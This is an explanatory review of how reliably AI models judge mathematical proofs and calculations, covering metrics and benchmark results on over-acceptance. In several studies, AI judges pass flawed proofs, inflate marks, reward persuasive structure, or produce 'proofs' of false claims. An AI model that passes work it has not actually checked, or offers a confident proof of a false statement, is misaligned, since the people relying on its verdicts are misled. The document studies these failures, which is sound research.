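# How reliably AI models verify proofs, calculations and engineering designs they cannot fully inspect

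## What a verifier does and why part of the work stays out of its view

An AI verifier is a language model, or a program built around one, that judges whether a proof, calculation or engineering design is correct. Researchers use verifiers to mark mathematics tests, pick the best of many attempts at a problem, supply the reward signal for training new models, and screen machine-written proofs before a human expert reads them.

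The candidate is the piece of work being judged, and the generator is the model or person that produced it. The verifier accepts or rejects the candidate. A language model in this role is also called a judge. A reference solution is a known correct solution that the verifier may receive for comparison, though often none exists.

Demand for this kind of checking rose sharply in 2026. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026), AI models seemed to offer proofs of decades-old conjectures every week that summer. In October OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts at once. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, the computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026) called the release industrial pollution. They argue that a proof becomes accepted mathematics only after people have read and criticised it, and that these people's attention is strictly limited. Their paper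 is a polemic, but people who build AI systems for mathematics describe the same bottleneck. "Verification has become the expensive step," according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), which presents several such systems.

### One verification from start to finish

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) includes the instructions given to its verifiers and some of the resulting transcripts, so readers can follow a single case. The verifier receives the problem and the candidate's full answer, but no reference solution. The instructions tell it to act as an impartial judge, identify mistakes, disregard length and formatting, write out its thinking, and finish with one of two labels, correct or incorrect. The model produces this text piece by piece, so the verdict, which comes last, depends on the explanation as well as on the problem and the candidate's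 answer.

One of Zhou and colleagues' alternative prompts requires the verifier to solve the problem itself before judging. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) reproduces a prompt with a warning that the proof may contain errors or omissions, along with the instructions the generator was given for writing it.

The problem in the transcript is to find the probability that two people, each choosing a number at random from the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), get an even sum. Of the 36 possible pairs, 25 consist of two odd primes and one is a pair of twos, so the probability is 26/36, or 13/18. The generator, OpenAI's GPT-4o, produced a solution with the false claim that both numbers must be odd, which leaves out the pair of twos and gives 25/36.

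The verifier, an open model called Qwen2.5-72B, wrote an explanation in five numbered points. It first confirmed the list of primes. In the second point, it repeated the false claim that both numbers must be odd, adding that a 2 would make the sum odd if the other number were odd. That is true, but it omits the case where both numbers are 2. The verifier then confirmed the 36 outcomes, the 25 odd pairs and the final division, and returned the verdict "correct". The other four points were sound. The model was also able to solve the problem. When it judged a clumsier, self-contradictory wrong answer to the same question, it worked out the right answer, 13/18, and rejected the candidate.

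A verifier's explanation can walk through every step of a candidate solution and only paraphrase it, without checking anything independently. Verifiers also sometimes reject a flawed proof for a reason unrelated to the flaw. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a test of university-level proof writing and proof checking, therefore scores verifiers once on the verdict alone and again on whether the stated reasons and the location of the error also agree with an expert's marking. The stricter scoring is called meta-verification.

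### Four limits on inspection

In the primes example, the verifier's input included the whole candidate, which was perhaps a dozen lines long. Verifiers often have less information than this, for four reasons.

The work may be too long or too dense to inspect in full. First Proof is a project in which mathematicians set AI systems problems from their own unpublished research. After its first round, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, estimated that the models had together solved about eight of ten problems, and had "also produced thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". In its account of that round, Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes crucial mistakes deep inside tedious calculations, where readers easily miss them. Human mathematics has the same problem on a smaller scale. Kevin Buzzard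 of Imperial College London, interviewed for Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, pointed to papers with twenty authors in which each author understands a part and nobody understands the whole. Even when software checks the logic, people still have to read the statements it proved, and *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) argues that the supply of qualified readers then limits how quickly the work proceeds.

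Sometimes the verifier receives only an end product. For a calculation, this is the final number, which a wrong method can reach by luck or through two errors that cancel. For a proof, the end product is even less useful because the question already states the conclusion. Kong and colleagues note that checking final answers cannot determine whether a proof is valid. For an engineering design, the end product is typically a rendered picture. A picture of a bracket shows only its outer surfaces from one direction, so a wall that is too thin or a hole that stops halfway may look exactly like a sound one.

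A verifier may have no reference solution to check against. An open research problem has no answer key, and a new design usually has no earlier part to match. This makes verification considerably harder, because comparing work with a reference is far easier than judging it alone. When Kong and colleagues had a model compare verifiers' reports with experts' marking of the same proofs, its scores agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. Studies of verification therefore tend to use problems with known solutions and hide those solutions from the verifier. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) did this in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, and also withheld software that checks formal proofs, to imitate the conditions of real research.

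Finally, the verifier may lack the competence to check the work. In another of Zhou and colleagues' transcripts, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. Bob chooses from six balls, two of which share a colour, and the bags match again if he picks either of those two, so the probability is 1/3. A small model got this right, but GPT-4o, acting as verifier, calculated 1/5 and rejected the correct answer because it differed from its own.

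The competence needed to check a piece of work depends on the task. Anyone who can multiply can check a claimed factorisation of a large number, however hard the factors were to find. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), an essay on university mathematics teaching, argues that unfamiliar problems and research-level arguments, where people most want AI's help, have no such quick, bounded checks, and that checking them takes the full competence of someone who could do the work. That may be slightly too strong, since a person can sometimes refute an argument they could not have produced. It does hold for accepting an argument, which requires ruling out every serious error.

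A verifier that cannot inspect the work properly still has to return a verdict, so it must rely on something else. Undergraduates often rely on appearance. *Ascertaining Learning* cites research that found students judging proofs may go by format, use of symbols or apparent authority. Appearance used to be some evidence of quality. Terence Tao of UCLA told Live Science that a terrible mathematician would also be a terrible mathematical writer, but that AI "has broken that signal."

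### A flawed proof that reads well

Surface evidence is what the verifier receives or attends to, including wording, layout, a final answer, or a rendered view. Underlying structure is what makes the work correct, such as the logical dependencies between steps, the cases an argument covers, or the exact geometry of a part. A standard classroom example shows how much the two can differ.

A graph, in the mathematical sense, is a set of points called vertices, some of which are joined in pairs by edges. A graph is connected if one can travel along edges from any vertex to any other. The claim is that every graph in which each vertex has at least one edge is connected. Leighton and Rubinfeld (2006), in *Graph Theory*, lecture notes for a course at MIT, give a proof by induction, a method that establishes a statement for the smallest size and then shows that its truth at each size carries over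 to the next:

1. A graph with one vertex has no edges, so the condition fails and there is nothing to prove.
2. Suppose the claim holds for graphs with n vertices, and take such a graph in which every vertex has an edge. By assumption it is connected.
3. Add a new vertex x. Since x must have at least one edge, it is joined to some existing vertex y.
4. From y there is a path to every other vertex z, so there is a path from x to z by way of y. The larger graph is connected, which proves the claim for n + 1 vertices.

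The claim is false. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois (2018) give a counterexample with four vertices, a, b, c and d, and two edges, one joining a to b and the other c to d. Every vertex has an edge, but no path leads from a to c.

Step 4 is about all graphs with n + 1 vertices, but the proof covers only those made by adding a vertex to a smaller graph that already meets the condition. The graph with two separate edges cannot be made this way. Removing any one of its four vertices leaves another vertex with no edge, so the remaining three-vertex graph fails the condition and the assumption in step 2 does not apply to it. Leighton and Rubinfeld call this a build-up error. To avoid it, they start with an arbitrary graph of the larger size, remove a vertex, apply the assumption and put the vertex back. That method immediately fails here, as it should, because the claim is false.

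The flaw is hard to catch. Testing small cases helps little, because the claim is true for graphs with two or three vertices and first fails at four. The argument also follows a pattern that can be valid. A later version of the course text, from MIT OpenCourseWare (2015), proves a different theorem about graphs by induction and notes that building up from a smaller graph would have worked there. A verifier that has learned what a good induction looks like will find all the expected parts in the false proof. To reject it, the verifier must ask whether the construction produces every graph the claim covers, and that question does not appear in the proof.

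### Measuring a verifier

A verifier can reject correct candidates or accept flawed ones, so measuring its reliability takes two numbers. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct candidates it accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of flawed candidates it rejects. The false acceptance rate, the share of flawed candidates it accepts, is 1 − TNR. A verifier with a high TPR and a low TNR tends to accept candidates whether or not they are correct, which is known as over-acceptance.

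Researchers combine the two rates in different ways. Balanced accuracy is their plain average, (TPR + TNR) / 2. A verifier that accepts everything has a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0, and scores 0.5, the same as a coin toss. *VerifierBench* (2026), a test of checking programs that AI models write (AdvancedMathBench has an unrelated component of the same name), rescales the average so that any constant verdict scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 100. Kong and colleagues use Balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the two rates:

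Balanced F1 = 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR)

Balanced F1 is a harmonic mean, so it is lower than balanced accuracy when the two rates differ. Rates of 0.80 and 0.80 give 0.80 on both measures, but rates of 1.00 and 0.60 give a balanced accuracy of 0.80 and a Balanced F1 of 0.75. A verifier that accepts everything has a Balanced F1 of 0.

### What an acceptance is worth

The probability that an accepted candidate is correct depends on these measures and also on the base rate, the share of all candidates that are correct. Suppose a verifier with a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.70 checks 1,000 candidate proofs. If half are correct, it accepts 450 of the 500 correct proofs and 150 of the 500 flawed ones, so 75% of what it accepts is correct. If only 5 in 100 are correct, it accepts 45 of the 50 correct proofs and 285 of the 950 flawed ones, so about 14% of what it accepts is correct.

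| Correct proofs among 1,000 | Correct, accepted | Flawed, accepted | Correct share of accepted proofs | Plain accuracy | Plain accuracy of rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 150 | 75% | 80% | 50% |
| 200 | 180 | 240 | 43% | 74% | 80% |
| 50 | 45 | 285 | 14% | 71% | 95% |

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, hides the collapse. It falls only from 80% to 71%, while the chance that an accepted proof is correct falls by four-fifths, because the verifier still correctly rejects many flawed proofs. Nie and colleagues point out that where valid solutions are rare, a verifier can even score high by rejecting every candidate, though it then finds none of the valid ones. Balanced accuracy doesn't reward this strategy, but it stays at 0.80 in all three rows, so it too needs to be reported with the base rate. Test sets can mislead about that rate. Zhou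 and colleagues, for example, gave their verifiers four correct and four incorrect answers per problem where they could, which is sensible for measuring the two rates but gives little indication of the mix a verifier will meet in use.

In research mathematics, the mix of correct and flawed proofs varies widely. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) builds a test from First Proof's second round, leaving out one especially error-prone system and any proofs on which the referees disagreed. Of the 16 proofs that remained, 3 were correct and 13 were flawed. In the third round, in October 2026, thirty experts reviewed five AI systems on ten problems, and a wrong proof could score below zero to account for the burden of reading it. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that the systems passed 9, 7, 4, 3 and 0 of the ten problems, with minor errors allowed. If the verifier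 above had the same two rates for every system, its acceptances would be right about 96% of the time for the best system, 56% for the fourth, and never for the last.

Nie and colleagues turn the same arithmetic into a cost for the human reader. With p for the base rate, the number of accepted candidates that an expert must read for each correct one is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p × TPR)

For the example verifier, this figure is 1.3 when half the candidates are correct and 7.3 when 5 in 100 are. In the second case, raising the TPR from 0.90 to 1.00 would lower it only to 6.7, while raising the TNR from 0.70 to 0.95 would lower it to 2.1.

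## How often AI judges accept flawed proofs

Researchers can measure how often a judge accepts flawed proofs only if someone competent has already found the flaws, which usually means paying mathematicians to read a lot of machine-written text. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026, and their results differ widely. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b rejected about 82% of the flawed proofs in one test and 39% in another. Since the model was the same, the gap must come from differences in the proofs, the marking standard and the help the judge received.

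### Hard university proofs

The lower figure comes from AdvancedMathBench, which Kong and colleagues published in July 2026. Its proof-checking component, VerifierBench, contains 888 proofs that AI models wrote for problems from university courses, textbooks and doctoral qualifying exams. Experts with doctoral-level training recorded each proof's errors up to the first fatal one. A fatal error breaks the whole argument, while a recoverable error is local and needs only a small correction.

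One published example contains both a fatal error and a recoverable one. The proof is meant to show that, of all curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. It shows that a shortest curve, if there is one, must be a circle, and concludes that the circle is shortest. The experts called this error fatal because the proof never establishes that a shortest curve exists. They marked an earlier error, a mix-up of two sign conventions, as recoverable.

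The judges received the problem and the proof but no reference solution. Each model judged every proof four times, and the table gives averages in per cent.

| Judge | TPR, verdict only | TNR, verdict only | TPR, reasons checked | TNR, reasons checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9 | 73.3 | 78.9 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 78.1 | 55.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5 | 66.9 | 82.3 | 51.5 |
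| GPT-5.2 | 66.9 | 65.0 | 66.9 | 50.8 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.8 | 63.1 | 80.8 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.5 | 55.2 | 91.5 | 43.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0 | 49.0 | 94.0 | 39.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2 | 38.7 | 95.3 | 32.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 93.8 | 35.0 |

Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62% of the flawed proofs. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting ("xhigh") accepted 27%, but it also rejected a fifth of the correct proofs.

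The reason-checked TNR includes partial credit, so it is not strictly a rate. A correct rejection earns full marks if the judge found every relevant error, 0.75 if it found the fatal error but missed lesser ones or added a few unfounded complaints, and 0.5 if its reasons matched the experts' poorly. Dividing the reason-checked TNR by the ordinary TNR gives the average credit per correct rejection, which is about 0.75 for GPT-5.5-xhigh and 0.92 for Claude Opus 4.8. Claude rarely rejected a proof, but when it did, its reasons usually matched the experts'.

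Kong and colleagues' choices make these figures lower than a judge would get on ordinary proofs. Before the experts started, the team had an open model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, judge each candidate proof several times. They dropped the proofs it judged easily and kept plausible ones on which its verdicts varied. The marking is also strict, because a proof counts as correct only if the experts found no error at all. Accepting an otherwise sound argument with a sign error therefore counts as a false acceptance.

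### The errors that got through

Kong and colleagues sorted the mistakes of two judges by type. GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted 112 flawed proofs. In 51, the flaw was an unjustified leap, where the proof asserts a substantial intermediate result without adequate argument, often with a word like "clearly". Another 15 had computational errors, and 14 left out a necessary case or derivation or stopped before the conclusion. Intern-S2-Preview-35B accepted 251 flawed proofs with a similar mix of errors, 40% of them unjustified leaps.

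Eleven of GPT-5.5-xhigh's 112 misses were citation errors, in which the proof credits a true statement to the wrong earlier step. Many human readers would forgive that, so about a tenth of the false acceptances are less serious than they look in the count. Leaps and omissions, which account for 65 of the 112, are harder to excuse. They resemble the false graph proof in the previous section, which left some cases uncovered.

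GPT-5.5-xhigh also rejected 95 correct proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. It treated conventional omissions, equivalent formulations and harmless notation choices as errors. An example of this mistake is a verifier rejecting a valid argument about stability because the argument uses a standard approximation without repeating the routine derivation. Intern-S2-Preview-35B rejected only 17 correct proofs.

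So the two judges apply different thresholds, but this explains only part of the difference between them. A stricter threshold alone would make a judge reject more flawed proofs but also more correct ones. GPT-5.5-xhigh has a balanced accuracy of 76%, against 67% for both Intern-S2-Preview-35B and Claude Opus 4.8, which suggests that it is also better at telling correct proofs from flawed ones.

### Whether good provers make good judges

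Kong and colleagues tested whether the models that write the best proofs also judge proofs best, using 31 problems of doctoral-exam level that appear in both halves of AdvancedMathBench. Each of eleven models wrote proofs for these problems and judged 91 AI-written proofs of them. The researchers then compared the models' rankings on the two tasks using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

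Stronger provers rejected more flawed proofs but also tended to reject more correct ones. With reasons checked, proving ability correlated at 0.784 with TNR, −0.492 with TPR and only 0.214 with Balanced F1. GPT-5.5-xhigh was the best prover, at 62%, but accepted only 53% of the correct proofs on these problems. GLM-5.2 proved 36% and had the highest Balanced F1. With only eleven models and 91 proofs, the exact correlations deserve little weight, but the overall pattern is clear enough.

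A model can also miss errors that it seldom makes. Structural errors (incomplete arguments and wrong internal references) accounted for 2 of GPT-5.5-xhigh's 94 failed proofs, but 25 of the 112 flawed proofs it accepted.

Kong and colleagues went on to train a verifier on expert marking, which did considerably better than GPT-5.5-xhigh and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a held-out sample.

### Marks that run too high

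Many graders give a proof a mark instead of just judging it correct or incorrect. In *QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours marking over 1,300 proofs, which five AI models had written for 272 problems in ten university subjects. Two experts marked each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. Marks ran from 0 to 1, and a proof needed at least 0.9 to pass, which allowed for an unexplained detail but not a logical error.

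Seven models then marked the same proofs. They had more help than the judges in VerifierBench because they received a marking guide for each problem, which the experts had revised until it matched their own criteria.

The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%, including 74.8% of those the experts had failed. GPT-5.2 Pro, which Gonzalez and colleagues considered the strongest judge overall, passed 74.1%, including 38.0% of the failed proofs. A judge's overall pass rate is a poor measure of its reliability, because wrongly passed and wrongly failed proofs can offset each other. DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the experts' pass rate, at 72.2%, largely because it passed 39.6% of the flawed proofs but also failed 12.3% of the correct ones, and these errors mostly cancelled out.

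Inflation varied by subject. In the subject where each judge inflated marks most, Claude Opus 4.5's average mark was 0.18 above the experts', DeepSeek-V3's 0.20, Qwen 2.5 Max's 0.30 and Llama 4 Maverick's 0.36. For Qwen and Llama, that subject was combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 were too harsh, with average marks 0.14 and 0.15 below the experts', probably because they penalised proofs for omitting routine steps that a specialist would leave out.

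Changing the judges' instructions made little difference. The judges stayed just as lenient when Gonzalez and colleagues asked for a simple pass or fail. When the researchers gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter guide that penalised using advanced theorems without deriving them, the correlation between its marks and the experts' fell only from 0.69 to 0.67.

*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on AI tools for economic theory, cites cases from QEDBench in which AI judges gave near-perfect scores to demonstrably false derivations and rewarded solvers for inventing algebraic facts that led to the desired conclusion. In one algorithms problem about arbitrary graphs, solvers assumed that the graph was finite so that their induction would end. The experts routinely took off 0.5 to 0.75 for assumptions like this.

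Gonzalez and colleagues also report that the experts penalised false premises, while the AI judges often gave partial credit for persuasive structure or for doing what the prompt asked. Credit for following the prompt is especially misplaced when the statement to be proved is false, because the solver should then say that it is false instead of producing a "proof".

### Errors planted in correct solutions

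In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors meant to lower the mark by a chosen amount on the usual scale from 0 to 7. This gave them more control over the errors than collecting naturally occurring ones would have. The resulting set, Trojan-Bench(H), has 48 solutions. Logical gaps are the most common planted error (35%), followed by misapplied theorems (23%) and conceptual errors (16%).

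The main measure is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which compares two sets of marks and penalises large disagreements much more than small ones:

QWK = 1 − Σ w(i,j) O(i,j) / Σ w(i,j) E(i,j), with w(i,j) = (i − j)² / 49

Here O(i,j) is the number of solutions to which the expert gave mark i and the judge gave mark j. E(i,j) is the number expected if the judge assigned the same marks at random. The 49 is the square of the largest possible disagreement, seven marks, so the weight runs from 0 when the marks agree to 1 when one is 0 and the other is 7. QWK is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

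Suppose an expert gives four solutions 0, 0, 7 and 7. A judge that gives 0, 1, 7 and 7 has a QWK of 0.99. A judge that gives 0, 7, 7 and 7 also makes one mistake, but its QWK is 0.50. A judge that gives every solution 7 has a QWK of 0, even though half its marks are right.

Two human annotators reached a QWK of 0.76 on the 48 solutions. Their marks were identical 58% of the time and within one mark of each other 85% of the time. Ospanov and colleagues cite 0.70 as an accepted minimum for automated scoring in education. The table gives each model's average over single attempts, with and without the reference solution and marking scheme. For models run in two reasoning modes, it shows the better one.

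| Judge | QWK with reference and marking scheme | QWK without |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Taking the most common mark from 16 attempts helped a little, but no model reached 0.70 even with the reference solution, and the best result without it was 0.53. The reference solution didn't help every model. Ospanov and colleagues examined why in the smaller models and found that these models often could not follow the solution and made things up instead.

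Giving a judge the reference solution could also change the direction of its errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave about 1.2 marks too many on average with the reference and about 0.6 too few without it. DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 0.3 too many to 0.9 too few. A likely reason is that the solutions with planted errors were lightly altered copies of the reference, so a judge comparing the two would find them almost identical. Whatever the reason, over-acceptance depends on the set-up as well as on the model.

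Ospanov and colleagues also propose a grading method, MABGrader, that doesn't require retraining the judge. It borrows from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Here the machines are the eight possible marks:

1. For each mark from 0 to 7, the model writes the best case for awarding that mark.
2. The same model, under a different prompt, picks one of these cases and rates its fairness from 1 to 5. The method rescales the rating to lie between 0 and 1.
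3. After trying every mark once, the method always picks the mark with the highest value of m + c√(2 ln t / n), where m is that mark's average rating so far, n is the number of times it has come up and t is the number of the current round. The second term favours marks that have had few ratings.

With c set to 0.25 and 16 rounds, most of the effort after the first eight rounds goes to the marks still in contention. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's QWK rose from 0.46 with the best majority vote over 16 attempts to 0.63, and the average amount by which it marked too high fell from over 1.3 marks to 0.3. Qwen3.5-27B's QWK rose from 0.41 to 0.57, but it went from marking too high to marking too low. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's QWK stayed at 0.66.

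MABGrader needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it cannot be used on new mathematics. The evidence for it is also limited to 48 solutions to six problems.

### An earlier result close to human accuracy

In 2025, AI models seemed nearly as good as people at judging proofs. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) collected 5,062 AI-written proofs, mostly for high-school competition problems, which 13 former olympiad contestants and finalists marked as correct or incorrect. On a test set of 292 proofs, GPT-5's verdicts matched the human ones 89.3% of the time, and the majority verdict from five attempts matched 90.8% of the time. Two human markers agreed with each other 90.4% of the time.

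The human figure comes from the tenth of the corpus that two people marked, rather than from the test set. Dekoninck and colleagues drew the test proofs at random, though, so the comparison is reasonable. Both figures measure agreement with a marker who is sometimes wrong. If markers err independently, 90.4% agreement implies that each is wrong about 5% of the time. On the same assumption, GPT-5 would have been right about 94% of the time, compared with 95% for a human.

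Other judges did much worse. GPT-4.1 scored 61.4%. Only 36% of the test proofs were correct, so a judge that rejected every proof would have scored 64%. Three of the four models that judged both their own proofs and other models' proofs were least accurate on their own. OpenAI's o3 judged 77% of its own proofs correctly and 85% to 88% of the others'.

The GPT-5 result seems hard to reconcile with VerifierBench, where the newer GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected only 73% of flawed proofs. The share of flawed proofs in each set explains little of the difference. GPT-5 made about 31 mistakes on 292 proofs, about 187 of which were flawed. Even if all 31 mistakes were flawed proofs it accepted, it rejected at least 83% of the flawed proofs. If 36% of the VerifierBench proofs were correct, as in the GPT-5 test, GPT-5.5-xhigh's error rates on VerifierBench would give an accuracy of about 75%. Claude Opus 4.8's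 would give 59%, below the 64% it would get by rejecting every proof.

The proofs themselves matter more. VerifierBench uses university and doctoral material, while the Open Proof Corpus uses mostly school competition problems. VerifierBench also leaves out the easy cases, whereas Dekoninck and colleagues sampled at random. The marking standards differ too, since the Open Proof Corpus guidelines specified which omissions and how many mistakes a correct proof could contain, and VerifierBench allows no errors. A judge can be close to human accuracy on typical competition proofs and still be unreliable on hard proofs selected for being difficult to judge.

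### How much a reference solution helps

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tested AI judges on 1,000 AI-written attempts at olympiad problems. Humans had marked the attempts from 0 to 7, with 6 or above counting as a pass, and each judge was given a reference solution. The published precision and recall imply that gpt-oss-120b accepted 89% of the passing proofs and rejected 82% of the rest. On a sample of 200, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also rejected about 82% of the failing proofs.

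Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rejected 49% in VerifierBench, a gap similar to that of gpt-oss-120b. Grayzel suggests that a reference solution provides work the judge would otherwise have to do, and does not claim that the results apply to judging without one. The reference may not explain the whole gap, because a pass mark of 6 allows small slips and olympiad problems are easier to check than doctoral ones. In the Open Proof Corpus, giving GPT-5 the reference solution lowered its accuracy by only 0.3 points. The largest gain, 4.7 points, was for one of the weakest judges. A reference probably helps most when the judge could not have solved the problem itself.

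Knowing only the final answer can also help. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b to compare a solution's final answer with the known one, then check that the written argument was complete. On 200 solutions, this filter was 93.5% accurate measured against GPT-5.4's verdicts, with people settling the disagreements. That standard is weaker than independent expert marking, and the method works only for problems with a final answer.

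### Exceptions and newer models

Over-acceptance is common in these tests, but not universal. GPT-5.2 accepted 67% of the correct proofs in VerifierBench and rejected 65% of the flawed ones, so it made frequent errors in both directions, at similar rates. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave marks that were too low in Trojan-Bench(H), both with and without a reference. On research-level proofs, *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) found that baseline judges missed flaws in invalid proofs and also rejected valid proofs on pedantic grounds.

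*TCSAlgBench* (2026) tests proof writing in theoretical computer science. Its verifier takes three separate votes from GPT-5.5 and accepts a proof if at least two are in favour. One of the benchmark's creators checked ten accepted proofs and found all ten correct. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because even if a quarter of all accepted proofs were flawed, a sample of ten would contain none about 6% of the time. The check also doesn't directly measure the true negative rate (TNR), the share of flawed proofs that the verifier rejects, since a strong generator may have submitted few flawed proofs.

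GPT-5.6 Sol is the newest judge in any of these tests. *SnapJudge* (2026), a paper mainly about detecting AI-written scientific text, had it rate the severity of problems in proofs from machine-learning papers on a scale from 0 to 10. The flawed proofs came from withdrawn conference submissions in which reviewers had pointed out an error. To make the judge focus on severity, the instructions stated that every published proof has some problem. It gave a score of 5 or more to 12 of the 17 flawed proofs and to 2 of the 13 proofs that reviewers had called correct. If a score of 5 or more meant rejection, the TNR would be 71% and the TPR 85%, close to GPT-5.5-xhigh's rates in VerifierBench. The true rates could be quite different, because the test used only 30 proofs and relied on reviewers' comments instead of full expert marking.

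None of these tests includes the GPT-6 or Claude Fable models as judges of proofs, but there is newer evidence about models as provers. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) ask models to prove claims that recent papers have refuted. In the August 2026 set, GPT-6.1 Sol never claimed to have proved one, while the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, sometimes did. *Theorist Toolbox* cites a 2025 test in which the strongest model "proved" about 29% of a set of falsified statements.

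This result doesn't show that GPT-6.1 Sol would be a better judge, because recognising that a claim is false is a different task from finding the gap in a proof of a true one. Using it to generate proofs could still make a judge's acceptances more trustworthy, because a generator that admits failure submits fewer flawed proofs, so a larger share of the proofs being judged are correct.

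## Why convincing errors pass

Several research groups have studied why judges accept flawed work by varying one factor at a time, such as the model that wrote the solution or the model that judged it. Most used problems with a known final answer, so that a program could sort hundreds of thousands of solutions into right and wrong without human markers. But this method counts a solution with the right answer as correct even if its reasoning is faulty. Most of the models the groups tested date from 2025 or earlier.

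### Better generators make less visible errors

Zhou and colleagues had 15 models solve problems from 12 test sets, eight of them in mathematics, and then had each model judge solutions by all 15. The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Strong and weak generators tend to fail on different problems, so the researchers measured the true negative rate (TNR) only on problems that every generator got wrong at least once in 64 attempts.

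On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the verifiers showed the same trend. They also accepted a slightly higher share of correct solutions from strong generators, so part of the change is a greater tendency to accept any solution. But Qwen2.5-72B also got worse at telling right from wrong. Even if it had accepted every correct solution by Qwen3-32B, its balanced accuracy would have been only 0.585, where random guessing scores 0.5.

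Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that weak generators make errors that are easy to spot. They had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, check 98,782 wrong solutions for contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or elementary facts, and missing final answers. Wrong solutions from better generators were less likely to have any of these flaws.

Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o both got the primes problem in the first section wrong, but only Llama contradicted itself. It correctly noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but later counted the sums of the ten pairs containing 2 as even and concluded that the probability was 1. The verifier caught this. GPT-4o made one mistake at the start and reasoned consistently from it, so a verifier that looks for contradictions finds none in its solution.

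This is a correlation across generators, so other features of strong models' writing may contribute too. The trend held for two reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before giving a verdict, for the larger Qwen3-235B, and under two alternative prompts, including the solve-first one.

In longer proofs, too, the weakest model's errors were the easiest to catch. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), experts marked each step of olympiad solutions written by AI models. When GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judged the solutions, all three caught errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest generator, more easily than errors by the other two.

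Checking therefore helps weak generators more than strong ones. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Zhou and colleagues found that Gemma2-9B was 10.3 percentage points less accurate than the larger Gemma2-27B. When GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the gap shrank to 2.5 points.

### Verifiers that compare with their own solution

Verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare the candidate answer with their own. If their own answer is wrong, they reject correct work, as GPT-4o did with the two bags of coloured balls.

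Zhou and colleagues measured how often GPT-4o wrongly rejected a correct solution after making a mistake in its own. They sampled 5,000 of its verdicts on correct solutions at each level of difficulty, then used GPT-4.1-mini to check whether the explanation contained GPT-4o's own solution and whether that solution had a mistake. The share of wrongful rejections with such a mistake grew with difficulty and reached 39.1% on hard problems. These mistakes are therefore a major cause of wrongful rejections, though most wrongful rejections must have had another cause, even on hard problems.

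*JURY-RL* (2026) gives a more recent example, in which the problem is to find the largest value of xy(72 − 3x − 4y) for positive x and y with 3x + 4y < 72. The answer is 1,152, at x = 8 and y = 6. If x = y, the expression is at most about 1,128. The judge assumed "by symmetry" that x = y, although the expression is not symmetric, and reached the wrong verdict.

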